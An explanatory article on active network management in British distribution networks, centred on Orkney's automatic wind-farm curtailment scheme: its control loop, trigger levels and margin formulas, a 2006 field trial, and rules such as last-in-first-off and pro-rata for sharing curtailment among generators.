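# Active network management: automatic curtailment of generators on electricity distribution networks

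## Why local networks limit generators and what automatic curtailment changes

Active network management (ANM) is the automatic, real-time control of generators, and sometimes of other customers' equipment, to keep a local electricity network within its limits. Software measures the power flowing through the network's weak points. When a flow comes near its limit, the software turns down wind farms, solar farms or other generators, and when the flow falls, it lets them increase their output again. The first British scheme to control several generators this way has run since 2009 on Orkney, a group of islands off the north coast of Scotland, and similar schemes now operate across Great Britain. UK Power Networks, which runs the networks of London and of eastern and south-eastern England, brought more than 313 MW of flexible connections into service in one year (*DSO Panel Report 2025/26*,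 2026).

Curtailment means holding a generator below the output it could produce at that moment. A curtailed wind farm loses income, but developers still agree to curtailment, partly because of what engineers built these networks to do.

### The network and its two limits

A distribution network carries electricity from the high-voltage transmission grid to homes and businesses, lowering the voltage in stages, commonly through 33,000 and 11,000 volts to the 230 volts of a household socket. In Britain, a regional company called a distribution network operator (DNO) owns and runs each network. The engineers who designed these networks expected power to flow outward to consumers and to need very little monitoring. *Active Power Flow Management* (Currie, 2010), the University of Strathclyde thesis that set out the Orkney design, describes the typical rural network as having long single lines,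 scattered customers, sparse measurements, few generators and hardly any equipment that staff can operate remotely.

The DNO's control room has a telemetry system called SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition). It collects readings and switch positions from substations and lets operators open and close some circuit breakers. But the operators mostly deal with faults and planned maintenance. Unlike transmission grid operators, they do not manage power flows from minute to minute.

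Two limits matter most for generators, and the first is heat. Current warms every line, cable and transformer it flows through. An overhead conductor that gets too hot sags towards the ground, where regulations require a minimum clearance, and in cables and transformers the heat damages insulation. Each piece of equipment therefore has a rating, a maximum current that engineers calculate from assumptions about air temperature and weather. Many components can exceed their continuous rating for a short while, which gives a control system time to react. Currie notes that some transformers can carry less power in reverse than in the normal direction.

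The other limit is voltage. DNOs must by law keep the voltage at customers' supply points between an upper and a lower bound. Consumption lowers the voltage along a line, and generation raises it. Engineers set the transformers so that the far end of a long line gets enough voltage at peak demand and not too much when demand is low. A generator at the far end can push the voltage above the upper bound, especially on a night when demand is low and the voltage is already high.

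Engineers call either limit a constraint when it restricts generation. Currie lists a third problem, the very large current that flows in a short circuit, but DNOs usually deal with it by installing stronger switchgear or rearranging the network. On Orkney, the DNO installed equipment that solves almost all the voltage problems, which left heating as the main remaining problem, particularly in the cables to the mainland.

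### Planning for the worst hour

A DNO has little measurement and less control, so it can do little about a bad hour when one occurs and has to rule it out before letting a generator connect. Engineers call this "fit and forget". Gemine, Ernst and Cornélusse (2016), in *Active network management for electrical distribution systems*, trace it to the time when all energy came from the transmission grid. Planners then picked a few critical scenarios and built lines and transformers strong enough for all of them, so they needed no continuous monitoring.

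The critical scenario for generators combines several pessimistic assumptions. Western Power Distribution, then the DNO for the Midlands, South Wales and the South West of England, listed them in slides published with MacLeman's in *Active Network Management (Orkney)*. Every generator runs at full output, demand is at its minimum, and the network is already at the top of its permitted voltage range. The planner also assumes the loss of one main circuit, a condition engineers write as N-1.

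In a worked example from Currie, two transformers, each rated at about 30 MW, connect a district to the rest of the grid. Demand in the district varies between 5 and 30 MW. If one transformer fails, the other can still export 30 MW, and local customers will always use at least 5 MW, so the planner allows 35 MW of generation. A stricter method, which the industry also recognises, ignores local demand and allows only 30 MW.

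On an ordinary afternoon, both transformers work, customers use 15 MW, and the generators, if they are wind farms, produce perhaps 40 per cent of their rated output, or 14 MW. The district exports nothing, although its equipment could send out 60 MW. The second transformer is there because British planning standards require a spare route for customers' supply, and for most of the year neither transformer exports anything. Yet the next developer who asks to connect hears that the network is full and that a new circuit will cost millions of pounds.

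Worst-case planning is still sensible. A district with 50 MW of unsupervised generators would eventually overload its surviving transformer, and the DNO cannot predict which night that will happen. Because it does not monitor the generators, the DNO has to leave capacity idle to prevent the overload.

### Three classes of generator and the Orkney sum

Orkney has about 11,500 electricity customers and two submarine cables to the mainland, each able to carry about 20 MW. Its DNO, now trading as Scottish and Southern Electricity Networks (SSEN), has connected generators on three different sets of terms over the years.

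Firm generators may export even when one main circuit is out of service. On Orkney, their total output is limited to 26 MW, because the remaining cable can carry 20 MW and local demand is at least 6 MW.

An older way to connect more generation is to make the additional generators non-firm. The DNO lets them run while both cables work and uses an intertrip to disconnect them automatically when one fails. An intertrip is a link that opens a generator's circuit breaker when a specified circuit is lost. On Orkney, it operates only if the islands are also exporting more than the remaining cable can carry. With both cables in service, the network can take 40 + 6 = 46 MW of generation at minimum demand, so about 20 MW of non-firm plant could be added to the 26 MW of firm plant.

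The non-firm terms drop one pessimistic assumption, the lost circuit. They keep the other two, full output and minimum demand. ANM generators drop those as well. The scheme regulates their output continuously by sending each one a set point, the maximum it may produce at that moment, and so the DNO can let them use whatever room actually exists. MacLeman, who managed research and development for the DNO, gave the sum for how much ANM generation Orkney could then take, in megawatts:

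20 + 20 + 31 − 26 − 20 = 25

The first two terms are the cables and the third is the islands' peak demand. They add up to 71 MW, the most that generators on Orkney could produce at once without overloading the cables. Subtracting the full output of the firm and non-firm generators leaves 25 MW. Currie gets the same 25 MW from slightly different inputs, a peak demand of 32 MW and 21 MW of non-firm generation. The calculation describes the network of those years. SSEN has since announced a large upgrade of the islands' local network in *New investment in Orkney's local electricity network will boost reliability and capacity*.

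The sum borrows its 31 MW from the hour of highest demand, and that hour is rare. For every other hour Currie gives a real-time version:

permitted ANM output = circuit capacity + current demand − current firm output − current non-firm output

The rows below put round numbers for Orkney into it. The demand of 18 MW and the half-output cases are illustrations.

| Situation | Circuit capacity (MW) | Demand (MW) | Firm output (MW) | Non-firm output (MW) | Room for ANM generators (MW) |
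|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peak demand, older generators at full output | 40 | 31 | 26 | 20 | 25 |
| Ordinary day, older generators at half output | 40 | 18 | 13 | 10 | 35 |
| Windy night, minimum demand | 40 | 6 | 26 | 20 | 0 |
| One cable lost, firm generators at half output | 20 | 18 | 13 | 0 | 25 |
| One cable lost, windy night, minimum demand | 20 | 6 | 26 | 0 | 0 |

The zeros are no accident. They are the two conditions for which the DNO sized the firm and non-firm classes in the first place. The older generators keep the access they always had, and the ANM generators absorb the variation. (The rows with one cable lost show what the cables could carry. DNOs typically set flexible generators to switch off during a fault, though SSEN kept Orkney's ANM generators exporting through one, according to PoliticsHome's *SSEN innovation allows flexible generation to continue to generate and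 export*.)

The scheme can apply the formula by measuring the flow in the cables, which approximately equals generation minus demand, so it does not have to meter every house and turbine. In practice, it begins to act at trigger levels somewhat below the cables' rating. Several smaller areas within Orkney also have their own limits.

The first ANM generator to connect needs only a little spare network capacity, which is nearly always available. The last of the 25 MW can run only when demand is high or the older generators are producing little. Wind farms of all three classes get much the same weather, so when the last one has wind, the older ones are usually generating too. Currie simulated a year on Orkney, adding new wind capacity one megawatt at a time. The first few megawatts each produced around 3,400 MWh, 39 per cent of the theoretical maximum, with almost no curtailment. By the time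 total capacity on the islands reached 81 MW, the newest megawatt could produce about 2,700 MWh at best, and only 1,800 MWh with the widest safety margin Currie considered.

That simulation deliberately went past 71 MW, and it shows that the 25 MW is not a firm limit. The calculation still assumes that every older generator runs at full output, which they often do not. With the prices and costs in Currie's model, new wind farms broke even up to a total of at least 74 MW. The next developer is deterred when curtailment would leave too little output to pay for the turbines. MacLeman also concluded from the working scheme that economics limited new connections before engineering did.

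### Faster than an operator, slower than protection

Before ANM, networks already had automatic protection equipment, which detects a short circuit or a severe overload and opens circuit breakers. It responds to a short circuit within a fraction of a second, but it is blunt and acts only after something has gone wrong. Control room operators take minutes to read alarms, decide what to do, make telephone calls and switch equipment. ANM is slower than protection equipment but faster than operators. Gill, Ault and Kockar (2013), in *Using dynamic optimal power flow to inform the design and operation*, put the response time of first-generation schemes at several seconds to several tens of seconds.

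Active network management (ANM) is needed because a gust front can raise the output of a group of wind farms faster than an operator could phone them. Relying on protection instead would mean disconnecting a whole circuit, perhaps with customers on it, when a small reduction at one wind farm would have been enough. Protection stays in place, with its own settings, in case ANM fails to act.

Definitions of ANM differ in emphasis. The Energy Networks Association, the trade body of Britain's network companies, defines it by its purpose, which is to use flexible customers autonomously and in real time to get more out of network assets without breaching their operating limits, and so reduce reinforcement, delay and cost. An earlier definition by the consultancy EA Technology, quoted by Currie, stresses that ANM takes "pre-emptive action", which distinguishes it from protection. The newest definition,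 in SSEN's customer guidance *Flexible & Curtailable Connections* (Guinard, 2026), is broader. It covers importing electricity as well as exporting it, and limits on the national transmission system as well as the local network.

DNOs use ANM for only some difficult connections. According to National Grid's *Active Network Management (ANM)*, the company's distribution business installs it where several complex constraints affect a number of customers over a long period. One generator behind a weak transformer may need only an intertrip.

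### What the generator gives and gets

Developers get a cheaper and earlier connection in exchange for accepting unpaid curtailment. UK Power Networks, in the same collection of slides as MacLeman, listed six generators with quotes for both a conventional connection and one under its ANM trial. A wind farm of 10 MVA (roughly 10 MW) was quoted £4.83 million for a conventional connection and £591,000 under the trial. The company described consistent savings of 80 to 90 per cent on the equipment each generator needs for itself, but savings on the total quotes ranged from 45 to 92 per cent. Only one of the six developers had accepted at that point. Developers pressed for some financial guarantee against heavy curtailment, but the trial offered none. They therefore bore the risk that the forecast of how often the network would be full was wrong, and a bank had to believe that forecast before it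 lent. SSEN's *DSO ODM Framework Update* (2026) still describes such connections as access now "with some level of compromise", and as a stopgap where new circuits take years to build. Guinard confirms that a customer on a flexible connection has no contractual claim to payment for curtailment. Since April 2023, however, DNOs have also had to offer a newer "curtailable connection", under which the customer may receive compensation once curtailment passes an agreed limit.

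## How the control loop measures, decides and acts

The output an ANM generator loses to curtailment depends on the speed of the control system as well as on the weather and local demand. A slow system has to start cutting generation before the flow reaches the cable's rating, because the flow can keep rising until the cut takes effect. The capacity between that starting point and the rating goes unused.

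The Orkney system began with a study by the University of Strathclyde and the DNO, which ran from June 2003 to April 2004 on a government grant of £116,100, according to *Economic and environmental benefits from adoption of active power network management scheme*, a case study from Britain's national assessment of university research (REF). Robert Currie, the researcher on that study, later designed the scheme in detail.

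### One cycle of the loop

The scheme has measurement units at the constraints, a local controller at each ANM generator's site and one central controller that exchanges data with all of them. To follow a single cycle, suppose that the scheme starts to trim when the flow in Orkney's two cables passes 37 MW, and that it aims to bring the flow back to 35 MW. (In the real design each cable has its own limits, so that the loss of one shows up as an excess on the other.)

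The wind rises and the flow reaches 38 MW. A measurement unit reads the current or power in the cable, and the central controller collects the reading. Once a flow passes the trim level, the controller collects readings from that measurement point more often. It also starts a timer, so that a brief spike, which does not harm a cable, doesn't trigger unnecessary curtailment.

If the flow is still too high when the timer runs out, the central controller calculates the cut needed to reach the lower figure of 35 MW, which is 3 MW. It starts with the ANM generator that connected last (the "last in, first off" rule). If that generator is producing 2 MW, its new set point is zero, and the next generator must cut the remaining 1 MW. If the next one is producing 4 MW, its set point becomes 3 MW. A generator that is off also receives a set point of zero, because otherwise it could start up a minute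 later and use the capacity that a generator with higher priority had just given up.

Each local controller passes the set point to the generator's own control system, which adjusts the turbines. After a fixed time, the local controller compares the generator's output with the set point. If the output is still too high, it orders the generator to reduce output to zero, and if that fails, it opens the generator's circuit breaker.

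As a final check, the central controller measures the flow in the cable again, because a cut of 3 MW at the wind farms may not lower the flow by 3 MW. It can revise the cut at intervals. When the flow has stayed below 35 MW for long enough, the central controller calculates how much room there is up to the trim level and gives it to the curtailed generator with the highest priority. The next generator gets none until that one is back at its full permitted output.

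Smarter Grid Solutions, a Strathclyde spin-out, later installed equipment with the same layout on Orkney. The Engineer's *UK's first smart grid* describes a central controller that gathers data from measuring devices around the network and sends instructions to generators.

### Why simple rules on ordinary industrial hardware

Currie designed the scheme to run on programmable logic controllers (PLCs), rugged industrial computers that repeatedly read their inputs, run a program and set their outputs. PLCs are common in factories and substations. DNOs already trusted them near high-voltage equipment, wind farm developers used them in their own control systems, and engineers in Greece had used them to impose network limits on wind farms. The scheme needed no new hardware. Its software is divided into small routines, so engineers can add a generator or a measurement point without rewriting the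 rest.

The alternative was to build the scheme into the control room's existing SCADA system. Several SCADA manufacturers said their products could already perform ANM, but Currie found little or no evidence of it. Separate hardware also reduced the risk to the DNO.

The choice of rule was harder because several more sophisticated ones were available. Sensitivity factors measure how strongly each generator affects the flow at a particular point. Current tracing calculates how much each generator contributes to an overloaded line. Optimal power flow searches for the best set of outputs that satisfies every limit. All of these require more information about the network than direct measurement does. They typically need an accurate network model and either measurements or good estimates of the loads and generators, and rural distribution networks had few measurements.

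Computing time was a smaller obstacle than the data and the DNOs' reluctance to trust the computed result. Currie cites tests from a British research project, Aura-NMS, in which current tracing and a constraint-solving method both produced answers in less than a second.

The Orkney rule uses direct measurement. If the flow at a constraint is 3 MW too high, the scheme cuts the output of the generators behind it by 3 MW. An engineer can check this calculation on paper. Currie thought that simple schemes were more likely to be used on a real network, and left artificial intelligence methods for later work.

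A rule of this kind contains no forecast. It responds to the flow a few seconds ago, and the flow may have changed by the time a wind farm adjusts its output. The scheme compensates by keeping some of the cable's capacity in reserve.

### The trigger levels, from reset to circuit protection

Currie's scheme takes a different action at each of several measured flows. The lowest is the reset level, which is 35 MW in the example. The scheme trims generation to bring the flow down to this level, and gives capacity back only after the flow has stayed below it for a time. If it released capacity right up to the trim level, the slightest rise in flow would force it to cut again, and the generators' output would repeatedly rise and fall, which control engineers call hunting.

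Next comes the trim level, where the central controller lowers set points. Most of the time nothing above this level should be needed.

If a generator responds too slowly or not at all, the flow keeps rising to the sequential trip level. The scheme then opens the ANM generators' circuit breakers one at a time, in order of priority, pausing after each, until the flow is low enough. This prevents one unresponsive generator from causing all the others to be disconnected.

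The pauses delay curtailment, so a flow can rise faster than the scheme reduces it. If the flow reaches the global trip level, the scheme disconnects every ANM generator that feeds the overloaded point. This level also protects against the sudden loss of one of two cables, which forces the whole export through the other. Afterwards, the central controller lets the generators reconnect in order of priority, for example one every five minutes.

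The global trip protects the non-firm generators. They agreed to be disconnected after the loss of a cable, and should not lose access because newer wind farms produce a surplus. The flow reaches the non-firm intertrip level, which Currie places at 100 per cent of the rating, only if the global trip fails to clear the overload. The intertrip then disconnects the non-firm generators.

Circuit protection is the layer above all of these. If a dangerous current persists, the protection opens the breakers on the cable and takes the cable itself out of service. It works independently of the ANM scheme.

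A failure in the ANM scheme therefore affects the newest connections first. It affects an older generator only if two levels of tripping fail to contain it, and the islands lose a cable only if a third level also fails.

### How wide the gaps have to be

The gap between one trigger level and the next is an operating margin. In *Active power flow management utilising operating margins* (2007), Currie and three colleagues wrote that the margins are essential to network security and strongly influence whether a generator's connection is profitable. The university later obtained a British patent on the method of calculating them.

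The principle is to multiply a speed by a delay. If the flow can rise by 4 MW a minute and the scheme takes 15 seconds to act, it has to act at least 1 MW before the limit. For the speed, Currie takes the worst combination, in which every generator is increasing its output as fast as it can while demand falls as fast as it can. Let F, N and A be the fastest rates at which the firm, non-firm and ANM generators can change their output, and D the fastest rate at which demand can fall, all in megawatts per minute. Then:

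global trip margin = (F + N + A + D) × (processing delay + trip time)

sequential trip margin = (F + N + A + D) × (processing delay + sequential trip time)

trim margin = (F + N + A + D) × (processing delay + response delay) + (F + N − A + D) × ramping time

reset margin = (F + N + A + D) × (processing delay + reset time)

The trim margin has two parts because trimming has two phases. In the first phase, the scheme is still measuring and calculating, and the wind farm has not begun to respond, so the ANM generators may still be adding to the problem. In the second phase, the generators are reducing their output, and A changes sign.

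Currie worked through several cases with a processing delay of 2 seconds, a delay of 1 second for each kind of trip, a response delay of 10 seconds, a ramping time of 30 seconds and a reset time of 20 seconds. In scenario 1, the mildest case, generation and demand change by 5 per cent of their maximum per minute.

Currie gives Orkney's capacities as 26 MW of firm generation, 21 MW of non-firm generation, 32 MW of peak demand and 40 MW of cable. SSE Power Distribution's *Registered Power Zone Annual Report* (2007) gives 15 MW as the ANM generation the DNO then expected to connect. At 5 per cent a minute, the rates are 1.30 MW per minute for firm generation (F), 1.05 for non-firm generation (N), 0.75 for ANM generation (A) and 1.60 for demand (D), which total 4.70 MW per minute. Each margin is subtracted from the level above it, starting from the 40 MW cable capacity.

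| Trigger level | Calculation of the margin | Margin (MW) | Level (MW) | Share of rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Global trip | 4.70 × 3/60 | 0.24 | 39.77 | 99.4% |
| Sequential trip | 4.70 × 3/60 | 0.24 | 39.53 | 98.8% |
| Trim | 4.70 × 12/60 + 3.20 × 30/60 | 2.54 | 36.99 | 92.5% |
| Reset | 4.70 × 22/60 | 1.72 | 35.27 | 88.2% |

These are the percentages that Currie published, and the same capacities reproduce his other scenarios too.

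The ANM generators can shed 0.75 MW a minute, while everything else can add 3.95 MW a minute, so in the worst case trimming slows the rise but does not stop it. The 2.54 MW trim margin provides 42 seconds between the trim level and the first trip. If the surge lasts longer, generators start to lose their connection even though they have obeyed every instruction.

Faster ANM generators, able to change their output by 40 per cent of capacity a minute, can shed 6 MW a minute. That is more than the other generators can add, so the flow starts to fall and the trim level can rise to 95.1 per cent. But faster generators also raise their output quickly when the scheme releases them, so the reset level has to fall to 86.0 per cent. Currie suggested slowing the release.

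The behaviour of the older generators and of demand matters far more. In the table below, the first figure in each range is for ANM generators that change their output at 5 per cent a minute, and the second is for those that change it at 40 per cent a minute.

| Scenario | Rate of change of older generation and demand | Trim level (share of rating) | Reset level (share of rating) |
|---|---|---|---|
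| 1 | 5% per minute | 92.5–95.1% | 88.2–86.0% |
| 2 | 10% per minute | 84.6–87.2% | 76.6–74.5% |
| 3 | 20% per minute | 68.8–71.4% | 53.6–51.4% |
| 4 | 40% per minute | 37.2–39.8% | 7.5–5.3% |

In scenario 4 the scheme would start trimming when the cables carried about 15 MW, and would not restore capacity until the flow had dropped to 2 or 3 MW. Currie doubted that ANM would be viable in that scenario. The two trip levels barely move, staying above 90 per cent even here, because their delays total only 3 seconds. Trimming has a total delay of 42 seconds, so volatility lowers its threshold far more.

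### Zones and limits inside limits

The cables to the mainland are only one of Orkney's constraints. A wind farm on an outer island may have to send its power through a weak local line first. Currie's design therefore divides the network into zones, each made up of a constraint and the ANM generators whose power can overload it.

To find the zones, an engineer starts at the point where a new generator will connect and works towards the main grid, asking the same question at each point along the way. A zone is necessary wherever

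power arriving from elsewhere + full generator output at this point − minimum demand at this point > capacity of the line out

Currie's example is a single line with four connection points, numbered from 1 (nearest the grid) to 4 (at the far end). Each section can carry 12 MW. The line already has 18 MW of firm generation, and a proposed 2 MW ANM generator would connect at point 4.

| Point | Firm generation (MW) | Minimum demand (MW) | Highest flow out, firm generators only (MW) | Highest flow out with 2 MW added at point 4 (MW) |
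|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 1 | 9 | 11 |
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 9 | 11 |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 8 | 10 |
| 1 | 6 | 2 | 12 | 14 |

The firm generators use the full capacity of the last section. The new generator causes no problems near its own site, but the flow out of point 1 could reach 14 MW. The engineer therefore puts a measurement unit at point 1 and creates zone 1.

If a second ANM generator, of 4 MW, connects at point 3, the flow out of that point could reach 11 + 6 − 2 = 15 MW, which is also above the limit there. This creates zone 2 inside zone 1, and the new generator is subject to the limits of both. A third ANM generator, at point 1, is subject only to the zone 1 limit, because its power never passes through the section beyond point 3.

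With nested zones, one limit may require a generator to cut its output by 1 MW and another by 3 MW. The central controller applies the larger cut. A 1 MW cut at a generator may not reduce the power flow at the constraint by exactly 1 MW, and the controller allows for this too. On networks that branch or form loops, power can leave by more than one route, and the engineer has to repeat the test along each one.

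For Orkney, Currie modelled four local zones inside a core zone limited by the cables to the mainland. In a simulation based on the windy year 2003–04, a 2.3 MW wind farm in one local zone lost 174 MWh to the local limit and 112 MWh to the cable limit. A 5 MW wind farm in another zone, last in the queue, lost nothing to its local limit but 4,134 MWh to the cable limit, more than a fifth of what it could have produced. With the lighter winds of 2005–06, the 2.3 MW farm lost about 2 MWh and the 5 MW farm about 13 MWh.

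The network's layout changes when operators open and close circuit breakers for repairs and after faults. The central controller therefore holds tables, prepared in advance, that list for various breaker positions which generators affect each measurement point and which margins apply. If no table covers the current layout, the ANM generators may have to stay off.

Zones also let the DNO begin with one constraint and one or two generators, then add zones as more generators connected.

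### The 2006 trial on a working wind farm

Much of this design assumed that a wind farm would follow instructions fairly quickly. Currie found no published record of how a wind farm responded to such a scheme. In 2006 the DNO and the university tested the response of a wind farm on Orkney.

*Actively Managing Wind Farm Power Output* (Currie, Ault and colleagues, 2008) reports the outcome of the trial, and Currie's thesis gives the details. Because of network constraints, the wind farm had been running under a fixed cap below its full capacity. The trial allowed it to exceed the cap when the network had room. Engineers installed a programmable logic controller (PLC) at a constraint on the network to measure and decide. They linked it by a private telephone-type circuit to a second PLC at the wind farm's substation. The scheme could choose among five set points between 73.3 and 86.6 per cent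 of the wind farm's rated output.

Two compromises affected the results. The wind farm's server had problems, so the instructions went through the DNO's SCADA system instead of directly to the turbines' controls. The engineers also could not be sure that the network would reach its limit in the time allowed, so they scaled up the measured current to make the controller register an overload.

The first tests covered communications and took place in light wind. In five attempts, an instruction from the central controller took between 4 and 8 seconds to register in the wind farm's control system. Most of the delay was on the route through SCADA.

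In stronger wind, the engineers then watched the wind farm's output for about 50 minutes. The table gives the six changes that Currie analysed.

| Change in output (share of rated output) | Wait before output moved (seconds) | Time spent moving (seconds) | Total (seconds) | Approximate speed (% of rated output per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 86.6% to 84% | 40 | 33 | 73 | 5 |
| 84% to 80% | 80 | 50 | 130 | 5 |
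| 80% to 77.3% | 30 | 35 | 65 | 5 |
| 77.3% to 73.3% | 20 | 90 | 110 | 3 |
| 73.3% to 80% | 50 | 100 | 150 | 4 |
| 80% to 86.6% | 40 | 110 | 150 | 4 |

The wind farm obeyed every reduction, and once it had reached a set point its output stayed below it. That was the most important result. (The two increases are harder to interpret, since they also depended on the wind.)

The wind farm was slow to respond, though, taking over a minute to cut its output by less than 3 per cent of its rated value. The message took only a few seconds, so most of the delay came from the wind farm's own control system. Nobody had designed or adjusted that system for this purpose, and Currie thought it could be made faster. He recommended that DNOs tell developers at the planning stage how fast their generators should respond.

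SSE Power Distribution reported that the trial had verified the control logic. Both the company and Currie describe the trial as closed-loop, but because the measurement was scaled up, the engineers could not observe whether cutting the wind farm's output relieved a real constraint. They also did not test tripping or the loss of a communications link. The trial involved only one generator, so it could not show how several would share a cut. Currie listed the safety functions and the effect on the measured current as matters still to be tested.

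The DNO also supplied records of the same wind farm's output in windy weather, which give some idea of the volatility that the margins have to cover. Over three days, the largest change from one minute to the next was about 5 per cent of rated output, and the average was 0.07 per cent. This is close to scenario 1, the mildest of the four. The combined output of several wind farms spread over a wider area would vary less, because a gust does not reach them all at once.

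But three days is a short record, and one-minute averages hide the sharpest movements. In a separate set of one-second readings, the output once jumped by 2.9 per cent in a single second, whereas Scenario 1 allows for 0.25 per cent over the 3 seconds its trips take. The timers are meant to stop the system from reacting to jumps like this. A timer also adds delay, so a longer one requires a wider margin.

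### What delay costs

The trial gives a way to test the delays that Currie assumed. His calculation allowed 12 seconds before a wind farm's output began to fall and 30 seconds for the fall. In the slowest reduction of the trial, those times were 80 and 50 seconds. With the trial's figures and everything else as in scenario 1, the trim margin becomes

4.70 × 80/60 + 3.20 × 50/60 = 8.9 MW

instead of 2.5 MW. The trim level drops from 92.5 per cent of the cables' rating to about 76 per cent. Even the quickest reduction of the trial, with 30 seconds of waiting and 35 of movement, puts it at about 88 per cent. The weather is no wilder in these cases and the cables are the same. The whole difference comes from the response time of one wind farm's controls.

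The DNO and Currie reached a similar figure using a different method. For their simulations of prospective generators, they agreed on a margin of 4 MVA for each cable, based on typical power flows and the cables' ratings. The combined margin of 8 MVA is a fifth of what the cables can carry. For the local zones, they used margins of between 2 and 4 MVA.

A wide margin loses more energy the more often the network is near its limit. Currie modelled a typical rural network in Britain with 31 MW of ANM generation and varied the total delay from 15 seconds to a minute, which widened the trim margin from 1.5 to 6 MVA. The wider margin had no effect on the ANM generators until their combined capacity reached 17 to 23 MW. Even the last megawatt to connect produced only 1.4 per cent less with the longest delay than with the shortest.

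A 7 MW marine plant lost the most revenue. According to Currie, its annual loss rose from about £8,000 to £59,000 as the delay grew. However, his figures for the revenue it earned fall by only £10,000 a year over the same range, which is inconsistent with that rise. Either way, the plant remained profitable, with an income of more than £1.1 million a year.

Old and new wind farms on Orkney tend to generate at the same times, so a wide margin leads to more curtailment there. In Currie's simulation of added wind capacity on Orkney, the newest megawatt could lose a third of its output under the widest margin.

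A DNO can choose narrower margins than the formulas give. Generators would then run closer to the limit and lose less output to trimming, but they would have less time to reduce their output before the scheme disconnected them. Currie proposed varying the margins instead. The worst combination of rising wind and falling demand is rare, and a scheme that adjusted its margins to forecasts or recent behaviour could use wide margins only when they are needed.

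## Which generator is cut first, and by how much

The central controller can calculate from its measurements how many megawatts to cut, but several different sets of cuts would relieve the same cable, and each would cost different owners money. DNOs therefore write a rule for sharing cuts into the connection agreement before a generator connects, and the software applies that rule whenever a flow gets too high. The industry calls these rules the principles of access. Developers and their banks need to know the rule in advance because it affects how much electricity a project can sell.

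### Sharing a cut of 3 MW

Suppose generators G1, G2 and G3 connected to a network in that order. They are producing 4, 3 and 2 MW, and the scheme has to remove 3 MW.

Orkney uses the "last in, first off" (LIFO) rule. Under this rule, G3, the newest generator, loses all of its 2 MW, G2 loses 1 MW and G1 loses nothing.

Pro-rata sharing gives every generator the same percentage cut:

cut to one generator = total cut × its output ÷ total output

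The three produce 9 MW together, so each loses a third of its output. Some schemes share the cut by rated capacity instead.

A DNO could also cut the largest generator first, which would take all 3 MW from G1 and need only one instruction. Or it could run a market and pay the generator with the lowest bid to reduce its output. If the bids per megawatt-hour given up are £60 from G1, £30 from G2 and £80 from G3, the DNO cuts G2 by the full 3 MW.

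| Rule | Cut to G1 (MW) | Cut to G2 (MW) | Cut to G3 (MW) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LIFO | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Pro-rata | 1.33 | 1 | 0.67 |
| Largest first | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Cheapest offer first | 0 | 3 | 0 |

Every row adds up to 3 MW. If cutting a megawatt relieves the constraint equally wherever the scheme cuts it, the rule has no effect on the total energy lost. This condition nearly holds for the cables between Orkney and the mainland, because all the islands' exports pass through them.

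On a network with loops, the choice of rule does affect the total curtailment. Suppose that cutting 1 MW at G1 lowers the flow there by 1 MW, but cutting 1 MW at G2 lowers it by 0.8 MW and at G3 by only 0.5 MW. To lower the flow by 3 MW, LIFO cuts 2 MW from G3 and 2.5 MW from G2, a total of 4.5 MW. Pro-rata sharing cuts 3.65 MW. The rule that curtails the least starts with the generator that has the most effect on the flow, and cuts 3 MW from G1. But this rule cuts G1 first every time, and it requires the sensitivity factors that the Orkney design did not use.

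Andoni, Robu and colleagues (2019) list eight curtailment rules in *Game-theoretic modeling of curtailment rules and network investments with distributed generation*. These include taking turns, starting with the generator that emits the most carbon, and starting with the one most likely to respond. The last rule is simple for the operator, but they judge it neither fair nor transparent.

### What happens when a fourth generator connects

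In the example, the network has room for 6 MW. Suppose G4 connects and produces another 3 MW. The scheme then has to remove 6 MW instead of 3.

Under LIFO, G4 loses its whole output and the other three generators lose the same amounts as before. Under pro-rata sharing, the cut to every generator rises from a third to a half, so G1 loses 2 MW instead of 1.33 MW, although nothing about G1 has changed.

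A bank can therefore assess a LIFO project by looking at the generators ahead of it in the queue and ignoring any that join later. It still has to forecast the wind and local demand. If a large factory closes, the network can absorb less generation, and LIFO doesn't protect the project from that. A pro-rata project's curtailment depends on all of this and also on how many more generators the DNO connects.

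The rules also give G4's developer different incentives. G4 adds 3 MW to the total cut. Under LIFO, G4 is cut by all 3 MW, while under pro-rata sharing it is cut by 1.5 MW and its neighbours are cut by the other 1.5 MW. Developers will therefore tend to build more capacity under pro-rata sharing, which may suit a DNO that wants to connect as much renewable generation as possible. In the hour described here, though, the network exports 6 MW with or without G4, because extra capacity produces extra energy only when the network has room for it.

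LIFO cuts all of G3's output because of its connection date, even though G3 loads the cable no more per megawatt than G1 does. The queue also rewards developers who apply early, including some who may never build. Cutting the largest generator first would give developers a reason to split one wind farm into several small ones. Cutting generators in order of their effect on the constraint encourages developers to choose better locations, but a later change to the network could move a generator up or down the order.

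A market compensates generators that reduce their output, but somebody has to fund the payments. Also, only two or three generators behind a rural transformer may be able to sell reductions, and they can charge a high price if the DNO has nobody else to buy from.

### Why Orkney chose a queue

The DNO on Orkney wanted to deter speculative applications that would tie up capacity, to share the capacity fairly and to leave projects commercially viable. According to MacLeman, it also had to avoid creating a hardware and software "monster". The DNO compared LIFO and pro-rata sharing with ordering generators by what he called the "X factor", which could be cost, carbon emissions or efficiency.

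Ranking generators by the X factor could reward cleaner or more efficient ones, but a project's position would be unpredictable and the order could discriminate between technologies. Pro-rata sharing spread the burden equally, but MacLeman said it was "not as simple as it looks", and it left the financial outcome uncertain.

The DNO chose LIFO because it was transparent, easy to implement and harmless to existing generators, according to Andoni and colleagues. It also fitted the priority that Orkney's firm and non-firm generators already had. A 2012 review by the consultancy KEMA found that LIFO worked commercially.

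MacLeman acknowledged that new generators could face heavy curtailment and that the order was neither the greenest nor the cheapest overall. The newer connections on Orkney included a community turbine on the island of Eday.

### Pro-rata sharing with a quota

UK Power Networks chose pro-rata sharing for its trial, Flexible Plug and Play. To deal with the open-ended risk, it limited how much capacity could connect on those terms, as set out in the slides published with MacLeman's.

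The quota is the generating capacity at which curtailment and network reinforcement would cost generators the same per megawatt. As more generators connect behind a constraint, each one loses more income to curtailment over its lifetime, but its share of the cost of reinforcement falls. Beyond the quota, the generators would do better to pay for the reinforcement.

At March Grid, several developers wanted to connect behind the same constraint. Reinforcement would have cost £4.1 million, or about £122,000 per megawatt of the 33.5 MW quota that UK Power Networks calculated. If a lost megawatt-hour costs a generator £75, then £122,000 would cover about 1,630 lost megawatt-hours, ignoring interest. That is roughly 82 hours a year at full output for 20 years.

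Developers could then ask for a worst-case estimate of curtailment, which assumed that the quota was full. The quota limited how much new generators could affect them, but it did not guarantee that the estimate would hold.

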